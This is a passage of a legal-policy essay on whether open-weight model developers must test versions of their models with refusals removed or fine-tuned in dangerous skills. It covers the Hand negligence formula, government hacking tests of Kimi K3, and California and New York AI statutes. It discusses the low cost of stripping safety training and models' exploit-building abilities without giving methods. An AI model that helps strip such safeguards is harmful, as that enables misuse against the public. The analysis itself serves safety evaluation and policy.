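Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) ranks Ergo first among American open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks it reports, and promotes the model partly on customers' ability to adapt it with their own data. The announcement's benchmarks cover coding, science and office work, so they don't show whether Amazon tested an altered version.

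Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities in fields such as weapons of mass destruction, and requires its developers to apply appropriate safeguards to any frontier model that crosses one. In January 2026, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues published an evaluation under this framework of Nova 2.0 Lite, a model that Amazon runs as a service. In a case about Ergo, a claimant would ask whether Amazon carried out a similar evaluation and which version it tested. The version may matter because Moonshot's model became better at hacking as it received more post-training.

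Such policies are now common among large companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published one, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The policies include commitments to test whether models are approaching dangerous levels of capability. Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list, although some of them publish the most capable open-weight models.

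A developer can promise to evaluate a model without specifying which version it will evaluate. Google and Nvidia both have policies, yet Casper and colleagues found no tampering evaluation in the reports on Google's Gemma 3 or Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano. Their sample did not include Meta or Mistral. The survey ends in October 2025, so it doesn't cover how any of these four companies tests newer models, such as Mistral Large 4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, which Amazon compares with Ergo.

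Judges often admit a company's own policies as evidence of what it thought prudent, but they are reluctant to treat them as the legal standard, because that would penalise companies for setting themselves high standards. The policies are more useful for showing that testing for dangerous capabilities is a familiar practice.

### Testing of closed models without refusals

Some developers of closed models have tested helpful-only versions for years. OpenAI had done so for several hosted models before gpt-oss. Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet lists helpful-only versions among those the company tested for dangerous capabilities.

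The practice is not universal. xAI reports in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) that it ran every evaluation in the card on a near-final release checkpoint. It tested whether the model refused dangerous requests and whether those refusals withstood hostile prompts.

xAI has a better excuse than an open-weight developer would. Users of a hosted model can't change its weights, so the version the company tests is close to the one an attacker must deal with. A helpful-only version of a hosted model matters mainly if someone finds a good jailbreak or steals the weights. It would be strange for the industry to treat this test as normal where attackers can hardly ever get the altered model and as optional where they can get it easily.

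A defendant could reply that the companies running these tests are among the richest in the field, and that closed-model developers need to measure hidden abilities to choose their server-side safeguards. The second point is true, but an open-weight developer can also use the result to decide whether to publish the weights at all.

### Outside tests of Kimi K3

Governments have tested some open-weight models themselves. In July 2026, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI jointly examined Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, while it was still available only as a hosted model. They reported their findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

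One test had 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and gave credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking the month before. K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

In the other test, K3 had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The network had no active defenders, so this result shows a danger mainly to small, badly protected organisations.

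These results also help interpret Moonshot's. K3 never ran code of its choice in the institutes' test, but it did so on a third of the tasks in Moonshot's in-house test. The two tests used different software and gave the model different help, so K3.1 Pro's 81.0 per cent does not mean it has an 81 per cent chance of breaking into a given system.

The institutes had the system-level safeguards on American closed models switched off, to reduce refusals and measure the models' full capabilities. They do not describe removing any safeguards from K3, but K3's own safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attempting attacks. The hacking results are therefore probably close to what a version of K3 without refusals would achieve with the same tools. They do not measure K3's abilities in biology, where removing refusals accounted for almost all of the difference in gpt-oss's results. The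 institutes also do not describe testing a version of K3 trained further in hacking.

The assessment appeared on 23 July, and Moonshot had planned to publish the weights by 27 July. That left little time to act on any bad results, unless Moonshot had seen them earlier. AISI intended to run its fuller set of hacking tests once the weights were public, which was too late to affect that release, though the results would inform later ones. A developer can't assume that a government will do the testing for it, but if it gives outside testers enough time and an altered version of the model to work on, it can use their findings as evidence of care.

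### Whether this amounts to a custom

The table sets out what open-weight developers have reported about altered versions of their own models.

| Developer and model | Version without refusals | Version trained in dangerous skills | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (August 2025) | Tested | Tested in biology and hacking | Scores and an outline of the method |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling (July 2026) | Tested | None described | Conclusions only |
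| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | None described in Maier's account | None described, but the company tested an unfiltered build | Scores for both builds on an in-house test |
| Nine other developers surveyed by Casper and colleagues (to October 2025) | None reported | None reported | None |

Open-weight developers as a group have no established custom of testing altered versions of their models, so a claimant could not argue that a developer fell below normal practice simply because it did not fine-tune its own model as an attacker would.

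A court could instead define the trade as companies that build highly capable models, whether or not they publish the weights. Testing without refusals is much more common in that group, though xAI's card shows that a developer can leave it out. A court would have good reason to use this definition for a model near the frontier, because the companies face the same technical problem, draw on the same research and hire from the same pool of people. For a small model built to run on a phone, other makers of small models would be a fairer comparison.

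The claimant can rely on *Hooper* even if the court finds no custom. On Hand's reasoning, OpenAI and Thinking Machines resemble the tugs that carried radios, because they show that the precaution was available and that competent people thought it worth taking. The argument is strongest for removing refusals, which developers know how to do and which is cheap even for a model as large as GLM-5.3. It is much weaker for training models in dangerous skills. Only OpenAI has reported a full attempt, using training systems that few others have, and a court would be unlikely to find other developers careless for not matching it.

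A defendant has a reasonable answer even on refusals. Hand could point to tug masters who had heard the forecast and turned for shelter, but no developer has publicly said that testing an altered version led it to withhold a model. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both went ahead with their releases. The defendant could argue that a test which never changes a decision is not much of a precaution. But the public record is selective, since a company that cancelled a release over an alarming result might never announce it. The gpt-oss test also produced a warning of sorts, by revealing knowledge of biology that the released model's refusals had hidden.

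The defendant's evidence of custom is not strong either. A practice is more persuasive when it reflects a considered judgement about safety than when it reflects haste or a lack of interest. The survey can show that most developers have reported no such tests, but not whether they considered the tests and reasonably rejected them.

How much this evidence counts could depend on when the developer released its model. A developer that published weights in June 2025 could truthfully say that nobody had yet reported such a test on a leading open-weight model. By December 2026, OpenAI's method had been public for sixteen months and at least one competitor had adopted part of it. If several more developers report such tests over the next year, a developer that still tests only the checkpoint it releases will find it hard to call that normal practice.

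## How much testing is proportionate

If custom doesn't settle what a developer should have tested, a court has to weigh the burden of the test against the danger. Learned Hand, the judge in *Hooper*, suggested a way to do this fifteen years later in another barge case.

### The Hand formula

In January 1944 a tug's crew adjusted the lines that held six barges to a pier in New York Harbor. The barges soon broke loose, and one, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull. She sank with her cargo of flour. Her attendant, or bargee, had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose. If he had been aboard, he would have found the leak and called for help, and two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat.

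In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless to leave her unattended. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if:

B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He noted that the danger was greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that tugs were constantly moving barges around wartime New York. Against this he weighed the burden of staying aboard, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daytime working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

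American courts rarely ask juries to do this calculation. But the American Law Institute's 2010 Restatement lists the same three factors, and lawyers on both sides use them in their arguments.

### Why a test needs one more step

Unlike a guard on a machine, which prevents injuries directly, a test prevents harm only if its result can change what the developer does. Similarly, the bargee could not have stopped the *Anna C* from breaking loose, and his presence would have been useful only because he could have called on tugs with pumps to keep her afloat.

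A version of Hand's formula for tests therefore has to include the chance that the test finds the danger, and the cost of acting on a wrong result:

net value of a test = p·s·H − (1 − p)·f·V − C

- **p** is the chance that an altered version of the model is dangerous.
- **s** is the chance that the test detects the danger if it exists.
- **H** is the net harm avoided by holding back a dangerous model, after subtracting the benefits that are lost with it.
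- **f** is the false-alarm rate, the chance that the test flags a safe model as dangerous.
- **V** is the benefit lost when a false alarm stops a release.
- **C** is the cost of the test.

The first term corresponds to Hand's P × L, and the other two together make up his B. The formula assumes that the developer would withhold the weights after any alarm and otherwise publish them. If the developer would publish regardless of the result, the test prevents no harm and wastes C.

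### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer about to release a capable model puts p at 5 per cent, s at 80 per cent, H at $500 million, f at 10 per cent, V at $30 million and C at $2 million. The test avoids an expected $20 million of harm. False alarms cost an expected $2.85 million and the test itself costs $2 million, so the test's expected net value is $15.15 million. A developer that skipped it would struggle to defend itself under Hand's formula.

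Suppose the model is small, with p at 0.1 per cent, H at $50 million and everything else unchanged. The table shows the result, along with the effect of changing p or H alone.

| Case | p | H | Harm avoided | Cost of false alarms | Cost of test | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable model | 5% | $500m | $20.00m | $2.85m | $2.00m | $15.15m |
| Lower p only | 0.1% | $500m | $0.40m | $3.00m | $2.00m | −$4.60m |
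| Lower H only | 5% | $50m | $2.00m | $2.85m | $2.00m | −$2.85m |
| Small model | 0.1% | $50m | $0.04m | $3.00m | $2.00m | −$4.96m |

Either change alone makes the test not worth running. With the other figures for the capable model unchanged, the test breaks even when p is about 1.2 per cent. But a low p does not excuse skipping the test if the possible harm is great enough. If p is 0.1 per cent and H is $10 billion, which is not a high estimate for a pandemic, the test is worth about $3 million.

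Even a free test of the small model would lose money, because nearly all the alarms would be false. After an alarm, the chance that the small model is dangerous is still only about 0.8 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent for the capable one. With evidence this weak, a sensible developer would ignore the alarm or, better, run a more accurate test rather than cancel a $30 million release.

A pass is not conclusive either. For the capable model, it lowers the chance of danger from 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show an AI system is dangerous but cannot show it is safe. That month, Anthropic said that even after extensive tests it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help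 moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

The formula also shows when a developer should not release an untested model. Releasing the capable model untested has an expected benefit of $28.5 million and an expected net harm of $25 million, so release is only just worthwhile. If p were above about 5.7 per cent, a developer that could not run the test should keep the weights private.

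Nobody can measure p or H this precisely for a real model. The formula is useful mainly because each side has to say which number it disputes.

### What the tests cost

Altering a model is the cheapest part of the test. Casper and colleagues say that even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, the attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) puts the cost of the computing needed to remove safety training at a few hundred dollars. Anthropic used about $4,400 of computing to alter GLM-5.3, a large model. Training a model costs far more. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 series would cost about $6 million at the prices of the time.

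No developer appears to have published the full cost of testing an altered model, which would include computing, question sets, expert graders, staff time and any delay to the release. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) presents a framework that counts burdens of this kind. They include computing, development effort and disruption to infrastructure or deployment, according to *Science Policy Forum Paper*, a summary by Irregular, an AI security company whose chief executive co-wrote the article.

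The $2 million in the worked example is a plausible order of magnitude for a test like OpenAI's, which assumes an attacker with a seven-figure budget, but it is far too high for a test that only removes refusals. A court should therefore ask what each extra stage of testing adds. Suppose testing the model with its refusals removed costs $50,000, and the full test, which also trains the model in dangerous skills, costs $2 million. For the capable model, each extra percentage point of detection is worth $250,000, so the additional $1.95 million is justified only if it raises the detection rate by at least about 8 points.

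In OpenAI's tests, removing refusals accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the rise in gpt-oss's score on biological threats. This suggests that the first stage finds most of what full testing would find, at least with the training data OpenAI had, although the results don't translate directly into a detection rate.

Mougán and colleagues wrote about the European Union's AI Act, and EU law has its own test of proportionality. A measure must be suitable for its purpose, no more burdensome than necessary, and not excessively burdensome for what it achieves. Irregular explains suitability as providing meaningful information about the risk in question. If that risk is what an attacker could do with the weights, a test that mostly measures refusals would not be suitable.

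### Whose budget the tester should match

The result of a test also depends on the resources of the attacker the tester imitates. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* sorts attackers into five financial tiers, with boundaries at $1,000, $50,000, $1 million and $10 million, and puts large-scale malicious fine-tuning in the $1 million to $10 million tier.

Few terrorists have spent that much on an attack. The taxonomy draws on a study of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The 11 September 2001 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 money. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $69 million on its sarin programme but killed far fewer people than the September 11 hijackers did.

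These figures show what past attackers spent, but an attacker can also use a model that someone else paid to alter. A developer who cites the figures to justify imitating an attacker with $50,000 could therefore underestimate the threat. Tse and colleagues divide those who might misuse a model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and say the interaction between these groups matters more than any one of them. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer should assess what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights.

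This argument is strong when attackers remove a model's refusals, since people already publish such versions for anyone to use. It is weaker when attackers pay for expensive training in dangerous skills, because a group that has spent millions of dollars on a weapon has little reason to give it away. A reasonable tester would always alter the model the way people who share altered models do, and would imitate an attacker who spends millions only when the model might help someone cause mass casualties.

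The twelve developer policies surveyed in the taxonomy differ on what kind of attacker testing should account for. Microsoft's says that testers should allow for the resources available to attackers, and OpenAI's aims at the high end of what attackers could be expected to achieve. Magic, a start-up, described the attacker as a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. The policies of Nvidia, Cohere and Naver do not describe an attacker for either weapons or hacking.

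The taxonomy recommends that developers write down their assumed attacker before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial's analysis in advance. In court, a developer could use a dated record of its assumptions to show that it had not chosen a weak attacker after seeing the results, and a claimant could challenge those specific assumptions.

The tester does not have to spend as much as an attacker. It knows its own model and already has the training systems, so it can do the same work for less. But it should not cut back on the number of attempts. The taxonomy cites work by Britain's AISI, which found that models succeed at more hacking tasks when they are allowed to generate more text, so earlier tests with tight limits understated what attackers could do.

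### Small and academic developers

Much of the cost of a full test is the same for any model, while the danger grows with the model's abilities. Requiring the same test for every model would therefore burden most the developers whose models need testing least. A $2 million test could easily cost a university laboratory more than it spent on the model.

Poverty is not normally a defence in negligence, because the standard of care is objective. A developer that can't afford a precaution it ought to take can keep the weights private. But most small developers don't need that defence, because their models usually have a low p and a low H. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between models with and without safeguards grows with model size.

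Supporters of open models worry that such requirements would harm competition. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones and leave leadership in open models to other countries. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and calls for protections tied to what is "real and demonstrated".

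These are good arguments against making every developer run a $2 million test, but they are much weaker against a test that costs a few thousand dollars and is one of the simplest ways to find out whether a danger is real. Microsoft adds, correctly, that open weights let a wide community find flaws and build safeguards. But most of that community can start only after the weights are out, so its work mainly helps the next release.

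Many academic developers fine-tune someone else's model. If the original developer has published results for a version without refusals, it seems reasonable for a laboratory that adapts the model to poetry or tax law to rely on those results. But a laboratory that adds a large body of virology papers has changed the ability that was tested and should run its own tests.

### Low scores on the released checkpoint

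A developer may argue that its model did so badly on the ordinary tests that further testing was pointless. Whether this is a good excuse depends on why the model did badly. A low score is evidence of limited ability if the model attempted the questions and got them wrong. But if it refused to answer, as gpt-oss did on the questions about biological threats, the score is almost no evidence of what the altered version can do.

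Even when a model genuinely fails a test, the result can understate what it is capable of. Casper and colleagues point to research in which training on a few examples, combined with longer reasoning, raised models well above their advertised performance. They add that researchers don't understand this untapped capability well in open-weight models. A score just below a danger threshold is therefore a poor reason to stop testing, whereas a score close to random guessing is a good one if the model rarely refused.

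The developer also needs to have chosen the right tests. GLM-5.2's behaviour in agent tasks showed that a low score on written questions does not justify omitting tests with tools.

### When a stronger open model already exists

The most influential case for judging open models by marginal risk comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who set out six steps for analysing any kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
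2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. In one of their examples, a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information is on the internet, so the model may have added little. They judged the marginal risk from open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, where defenders could use the same tools, and considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

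The judgement about hacking shows how quickly such findings can go out of date. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to find flaws automatically. By late 2026, GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on part of Chrome. Kapoor and colleagues had expected the risk to change as models and defences improved. They warned that their framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

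The US government took up the idea a few months later in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which used marginal risk so that open models would not face much stricter treatment than other systems posing similar risks. Critics have since objected to the choice of baseline. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel call OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing models "a moving target". *Beyond the Binary* describes how quickly the target moves, with open models nearly catching up with new closed ones within months.

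In the formula, marginal risk affects H. If an attacker could do 90 per cent of the harm with another free model, H for the capable model falls from $500 million to $50 million, and the $2 million test is no longer worth running. A stronger open model can therefore be a good reason not to run a full test. But the developer has to know that the other model is stronger in the relevant respect, which requires comparing like with like. If it compares its own model with refusals intact against a rival without them, it could easily conclude that its model adds no risk even when it does.

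Wallace and colleagues were right to alter gpt-oss before comparing it with other models. A developer that skips the alteration and asserts that better models exist is guessing at the size of a difference it hasn't measured. That guess may be safe for a model that trails far behind the leaders on everything, but it is much less safe for one that trails by a few points overall and has had unusual amounts of training in chemistry or network security.

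Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware. If a new model matched its scores but ran on a laptop, far more people could use the same abilities, so the new model's marginal risk would be substantial.

### Many small additions

Marginal risk is also a weak measure when developers release models one after another. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which each release adds little risk but the total becomes large. It proposes setting a tolerable level of risk first and judging marginal risk against that level.

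Suppose each new model makes a certain kind of attack 8 per cent more likely than the model before it. Every developer could honestly say that its release changed little, but after ten releases the attack would be more than twice as likely. If developers instead compared each model with a fixed level of risk, one of them would eventually have to stop.

Petropoulos and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable tests. The next developer can cite those models to argue that its own adds little risk. If courts accepted that argument without question, each careless release would make the next one easier to defend as careful.

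Kapoor and colleagues fairly answer part of this by pointing out that defences improve too. The *International AI Safety Report* agrees that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable. Tse and colleagues account for this in their framework by setting the threshold according to how much harm society can absorb at the time. But defences don't automatically improve as fast as models, and a developer that relies on them should be able to name them.

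Negligence law deals poorly with accumulated risk because a court judges one defendant's conduct at a time. A court can fairly ask whether a developer's test was worth its cost, given the other models then available, but it can't easily hold the tenth developer responsible for risk added by the previous nine. Regulators or an agreed industry standard would be better suited to setting a fixed threshold, although a court could take such a standard into account once it existed.

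### Improvement after release

Testers can use only the methods available before release, but attackers keep the weights for years. Better scaffolding, cheaper training and new data can make an old model more capable, so it could cross a danger threshold long after release, even if no one has changed its weights.

A developer has most reason to allow for improvements in attack methods during the first year or so after release, and need not predict the distant future. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), reports estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. At that pace, someone with a new attack method would usually apply it to a newer and better free model, so an older model adds less to the danger as others overtake it. If open releases slowed down, the developer of the last strong model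 would have to look further ahead.

The lag also gives developers some warning, because closed models with the latest tools show roughly what open ones may do some months later. NTIA recommended in 2024 that the government track this lag. It also cautioned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after models with the dangerous abilities had been built or released.

It is harder to say how large the safety margin should be. Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models should count as dangerous at a lower measured ability than closed ones, but they don't say how much lower. A developer could estimate the margin from its own results. In OpenAI's tests, giving gpt-oss a web browser alone raised its score for practical biological knowledge by more than 8 points. If an altered model scored 5 points below its developer's limit on a similar test, the developer could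 hardly call that margin safe, since one ordinary tool made a bigger difference to gpt-oss.

Retesting after release is useful to the extent that it can still change a decision. The developer can still warn users, ask hosting sites to take down copies, tell defenders what to expect and change its plans for the next model. These steps are worth taking after a serious discovery, but they would seldom justify repeating a $2 million test every few months on a model that better ones have overtaken.

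The case for testing is much stronger when the developer is about to publish something new. Tse and colleagues want the developer to retest the affected parts whenever the training data, post-training methods, architecture, tool use or release method changes materially. A developer that relies on last year's results to publish an updated model has skipped a test that could still have changed its decision.

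Releasing a model in stages, as Thinking Machines recommends, can also give a developer more time before the weights are public. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through its own servers, and published the weights last. Z.ai co-wrote the framework, so this is partly the company's own account of its release.

### Workable rules

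Courts decide what care was reasonable after harm has occurred, but developers need to know beforehand what to test. Few developers yet match their testing to the risk. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four of the paper's criteria for proportional evaluation, and most met none.

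The simplest rule would require every developer to test a version of its model that has been altered to stop refusing requests. The test is cheap, covers the alteration developers should most expect, and shows whether a low score comes from lack of knowledge or from refusals. Its main weakness for small models is false alarms, but these matter much less if an alarm leads to further review instead of a cancelled release. Suppose the test of the small model costs $2,000, and an alarm leads to a $50,000 expert review that always gives the right answer. The test still avoids an expected $40,000 of harm, and the expected cost of review is about $5,000. Its net value is about $33,000, compared with a loss of nearly $5 million under the earlier assumptions. A developer could still reasonably skip the test for a model too weak to answer ordinary science questions.

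A second rule would require full adversarial training, in which the developer also trains the model in dangerous skills, only for models above a capability threshold. Petropoulos and colleagues favour this kind of tiered approach. Tse and colleagues would require the most intensive testing for models more capable than the best closed models, standard tests for models that match them, and simplified tests for models well below them.

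Testing tiers defined relative to the best closed models shift as those models improve, which is also the problem with marginal risk. A model well below the leaders in late 2026 may be more dangerous than the leaders of 2025, yet it would qualify for simplified tests. A fixed level of ability would be a better trigger for full testing. The developer should measure that ability in a version without refusals, since the released checkpoint might fall below the threshold only because it declines to answer. This inexpensive test has to come first because its result determines how much further testing is required.

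Shared or government testing would help developers that lack dangerous question sets, secure facilities or expert graders. One body could build these once and use them for many models. It could also remove the refusals from each leading open model, test it, and keep the scores as a common baseline. This would solve a problem OpenAI faced, because it lacked the capacity to retrain its rivals' models. NTIA urged the US government to maintain and strengthen its own technical expertise to evaluate such evidence.

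The British and American institutes' joint tests of Kimi K3 show that governments can do some of this testing before weights are public. But developers can't count on that help. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models. Until developers can rely on government testing, it is reasonable to expect a small developer to run the cheap test itself, and to seek outside help or delay the release if the result is alarming.

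## What statutes, codes and official guidance require

Legislatures and regulators can settle in advance whether a developer must test altered versions of its model, a question a court would otherwise decide after someone has been hurt. No American statute in force in December 2026 appears to require such tests. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required them, but the governor vetoed it. The European Union comes closest to a binding rule, and several official bodies recommend the tests without requiring them.

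### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Its definition of "post-training modification" covered all three kinds of altered version, listing fine-tuning, removing safeguards against misuse, giving the model access to tools or data, and combining it with other software.

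Before training such a model, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol with a testing procedure designed with reasonable care to find out whether the model or its "derivatives" posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The protocol would also have had to describe in detail how the tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications. The developer could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm. A developer that tested only the released checkpoint could hardly have met these requirements.

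The bill left open how much testing was enough. It listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, none of them conclusive: the quality of its protocol, whether it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of "comparably powerful models", and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. Custom would therefore have counted as evidence, much as it does under *Hooper*. The comparison would have included developers that keep their weights private.

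Under the bill, harm did not count as critical harm if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than covered models and their derivatives. A developer could have pointed to a textbook or a website as such a source, but not to a rival's covered model. Developers therefore could not have excused each new release by citing earlier ones.

An early draft of the California bill was stricter than the final version, which imposed a duty of reasonable care. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the draft, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability, allowing for a margin of safety and for post-training modifications. Few developers of highly capable open-weight models could have done this, since tests can't prove a model safe.

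### Who would have been responsible for a fine-tuned model

SB 1047 set a computing threshold for when a fine-tuned model stopped being the original developer's responsibility. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer. A model fine-tuned less than that was meant to be a derivative of the original. Unmodified copies, copies altered without fine-tuning and copies combined with other software would also have been derivatives.

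The limit of 3 × 10^25 operations was very high. A high-end graphics processor running at 40 per cent of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so reaching it would take about 21 million processor-hours and cost about $42 million at $2 an hour. That is ten times the processor time OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b and nearly 10,000 times what Anthropic's team used to remove the refusals from GLM-5.3.

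The original developer's duties would therefore have covered almost any version an attacker could make. This makes sense for a model that has only lost its refusals, but it is harder to justify for one that someone else has spent $20 million training in dangerous skills. The developer owed only reasonable care, though, and could have argued that such an attack was too unlikely to be worth testing for.

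The definition of a fine-tuned derivative was also badly drafted. Read literally, it covered only fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million, which would have excluded even fine-tuning by the attacker in OpenAI's study, who had a seven-figure budget. The drafters probably meant $10 million to be the maximum. Even on the literal reading, the developer's protocol had to cover post-training modifications, whatever they cost.

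### Objections and the veto

Much of the opposition to the bill concerned developers' responsibility for changes made by others. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune (2024) that the bill would hold the original developer liable for misuse alongside the person responsible. A Fortune report (2024) a few weeks earlier described developers' fear of liability for models that their customers had modified. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, predicted in a statement quoted by Reason that developers would stop releasing open models in response.

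Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who writes about AI, replied to Li that this did not match his understanding of the bill. The text largely supports him. The bill penalised developers for breaking its rules, including the duty of reasonable care, rather than for every misuse of their models. Only the state's Attorney General could sue under it.

Lofgren's prediction is harder to dismiss, because the bill prohibited releasing a model if its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. If tests had shown that a version with its refusals removed was dangerous enough, the developer might have been able to comply only by keeping the weights private. Supporters could fairly answer that this was the purpose of the rule, and that it applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train.

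Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill for a different reason. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected to choosing which models to regulate by their size and cost, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He thought the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". His message did not mention open weights or modified models, so the veto is poor evidence that California rejected testing altered versions. If anything, his objection to size limits favours testing more models.

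### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

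SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what they do about it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. Frontier developers with less revenue need to publish only basic information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

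Neither law expressly requires tests of altered versions. An earlier print of the RAISE bill, published by the New York State Senate, came much closer, requiring developers to describe how their tests assessed whether someone could modify the model, or combine it with other software, in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended act, set out in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), closely follows SB 53 and omits the wording about modification.

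A claimant could still argue that both laws cover altered versions by implication. Both define deployment as making a model available "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", and both define catastrophic risk to include a foreseeable risk that deployment will materially contribute to mass deaths. If a developer deploys a model partly by letting people modify it, the foreseeable results of modification seem to belong in the assessment. This reading is reasonable, but neither law specifies how to assess those results, and a developer could comply by discussing them briefly without running any tests.

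Two other provisions could matter more in practice. Large developers face penalties for failing to follow their own frameworks, so a developer that promises to test a version of its model without refusals must do so. Because making that promise is voluntary, the penalties also give developers a reason to promise less. Both laws also prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that advertised a score of zero on a biological-weapons test without explaining that the model had refused every question could violate this rule, unless it had acted reasonably and in good faith.

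The threshold leaves out many open-weight models. OpenAI spent 2.1 million processor-hours on gpt-oss-120b. Even if the processors had run at their full rated speed of about 10^15 operations a second, the total would be about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. Neither law would have required OpenAI to assess this model, although its altered versions have had the most thorough published tests of any open-weight model's. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

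The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the rulemaking power of New York's financial services department as broad. Under the amended act, the department's new AI office may consider further reporting requirements, and it might ask developers to publish results for altered versions. A separate bill in the state Senate would require the office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028.

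### The European code of practice

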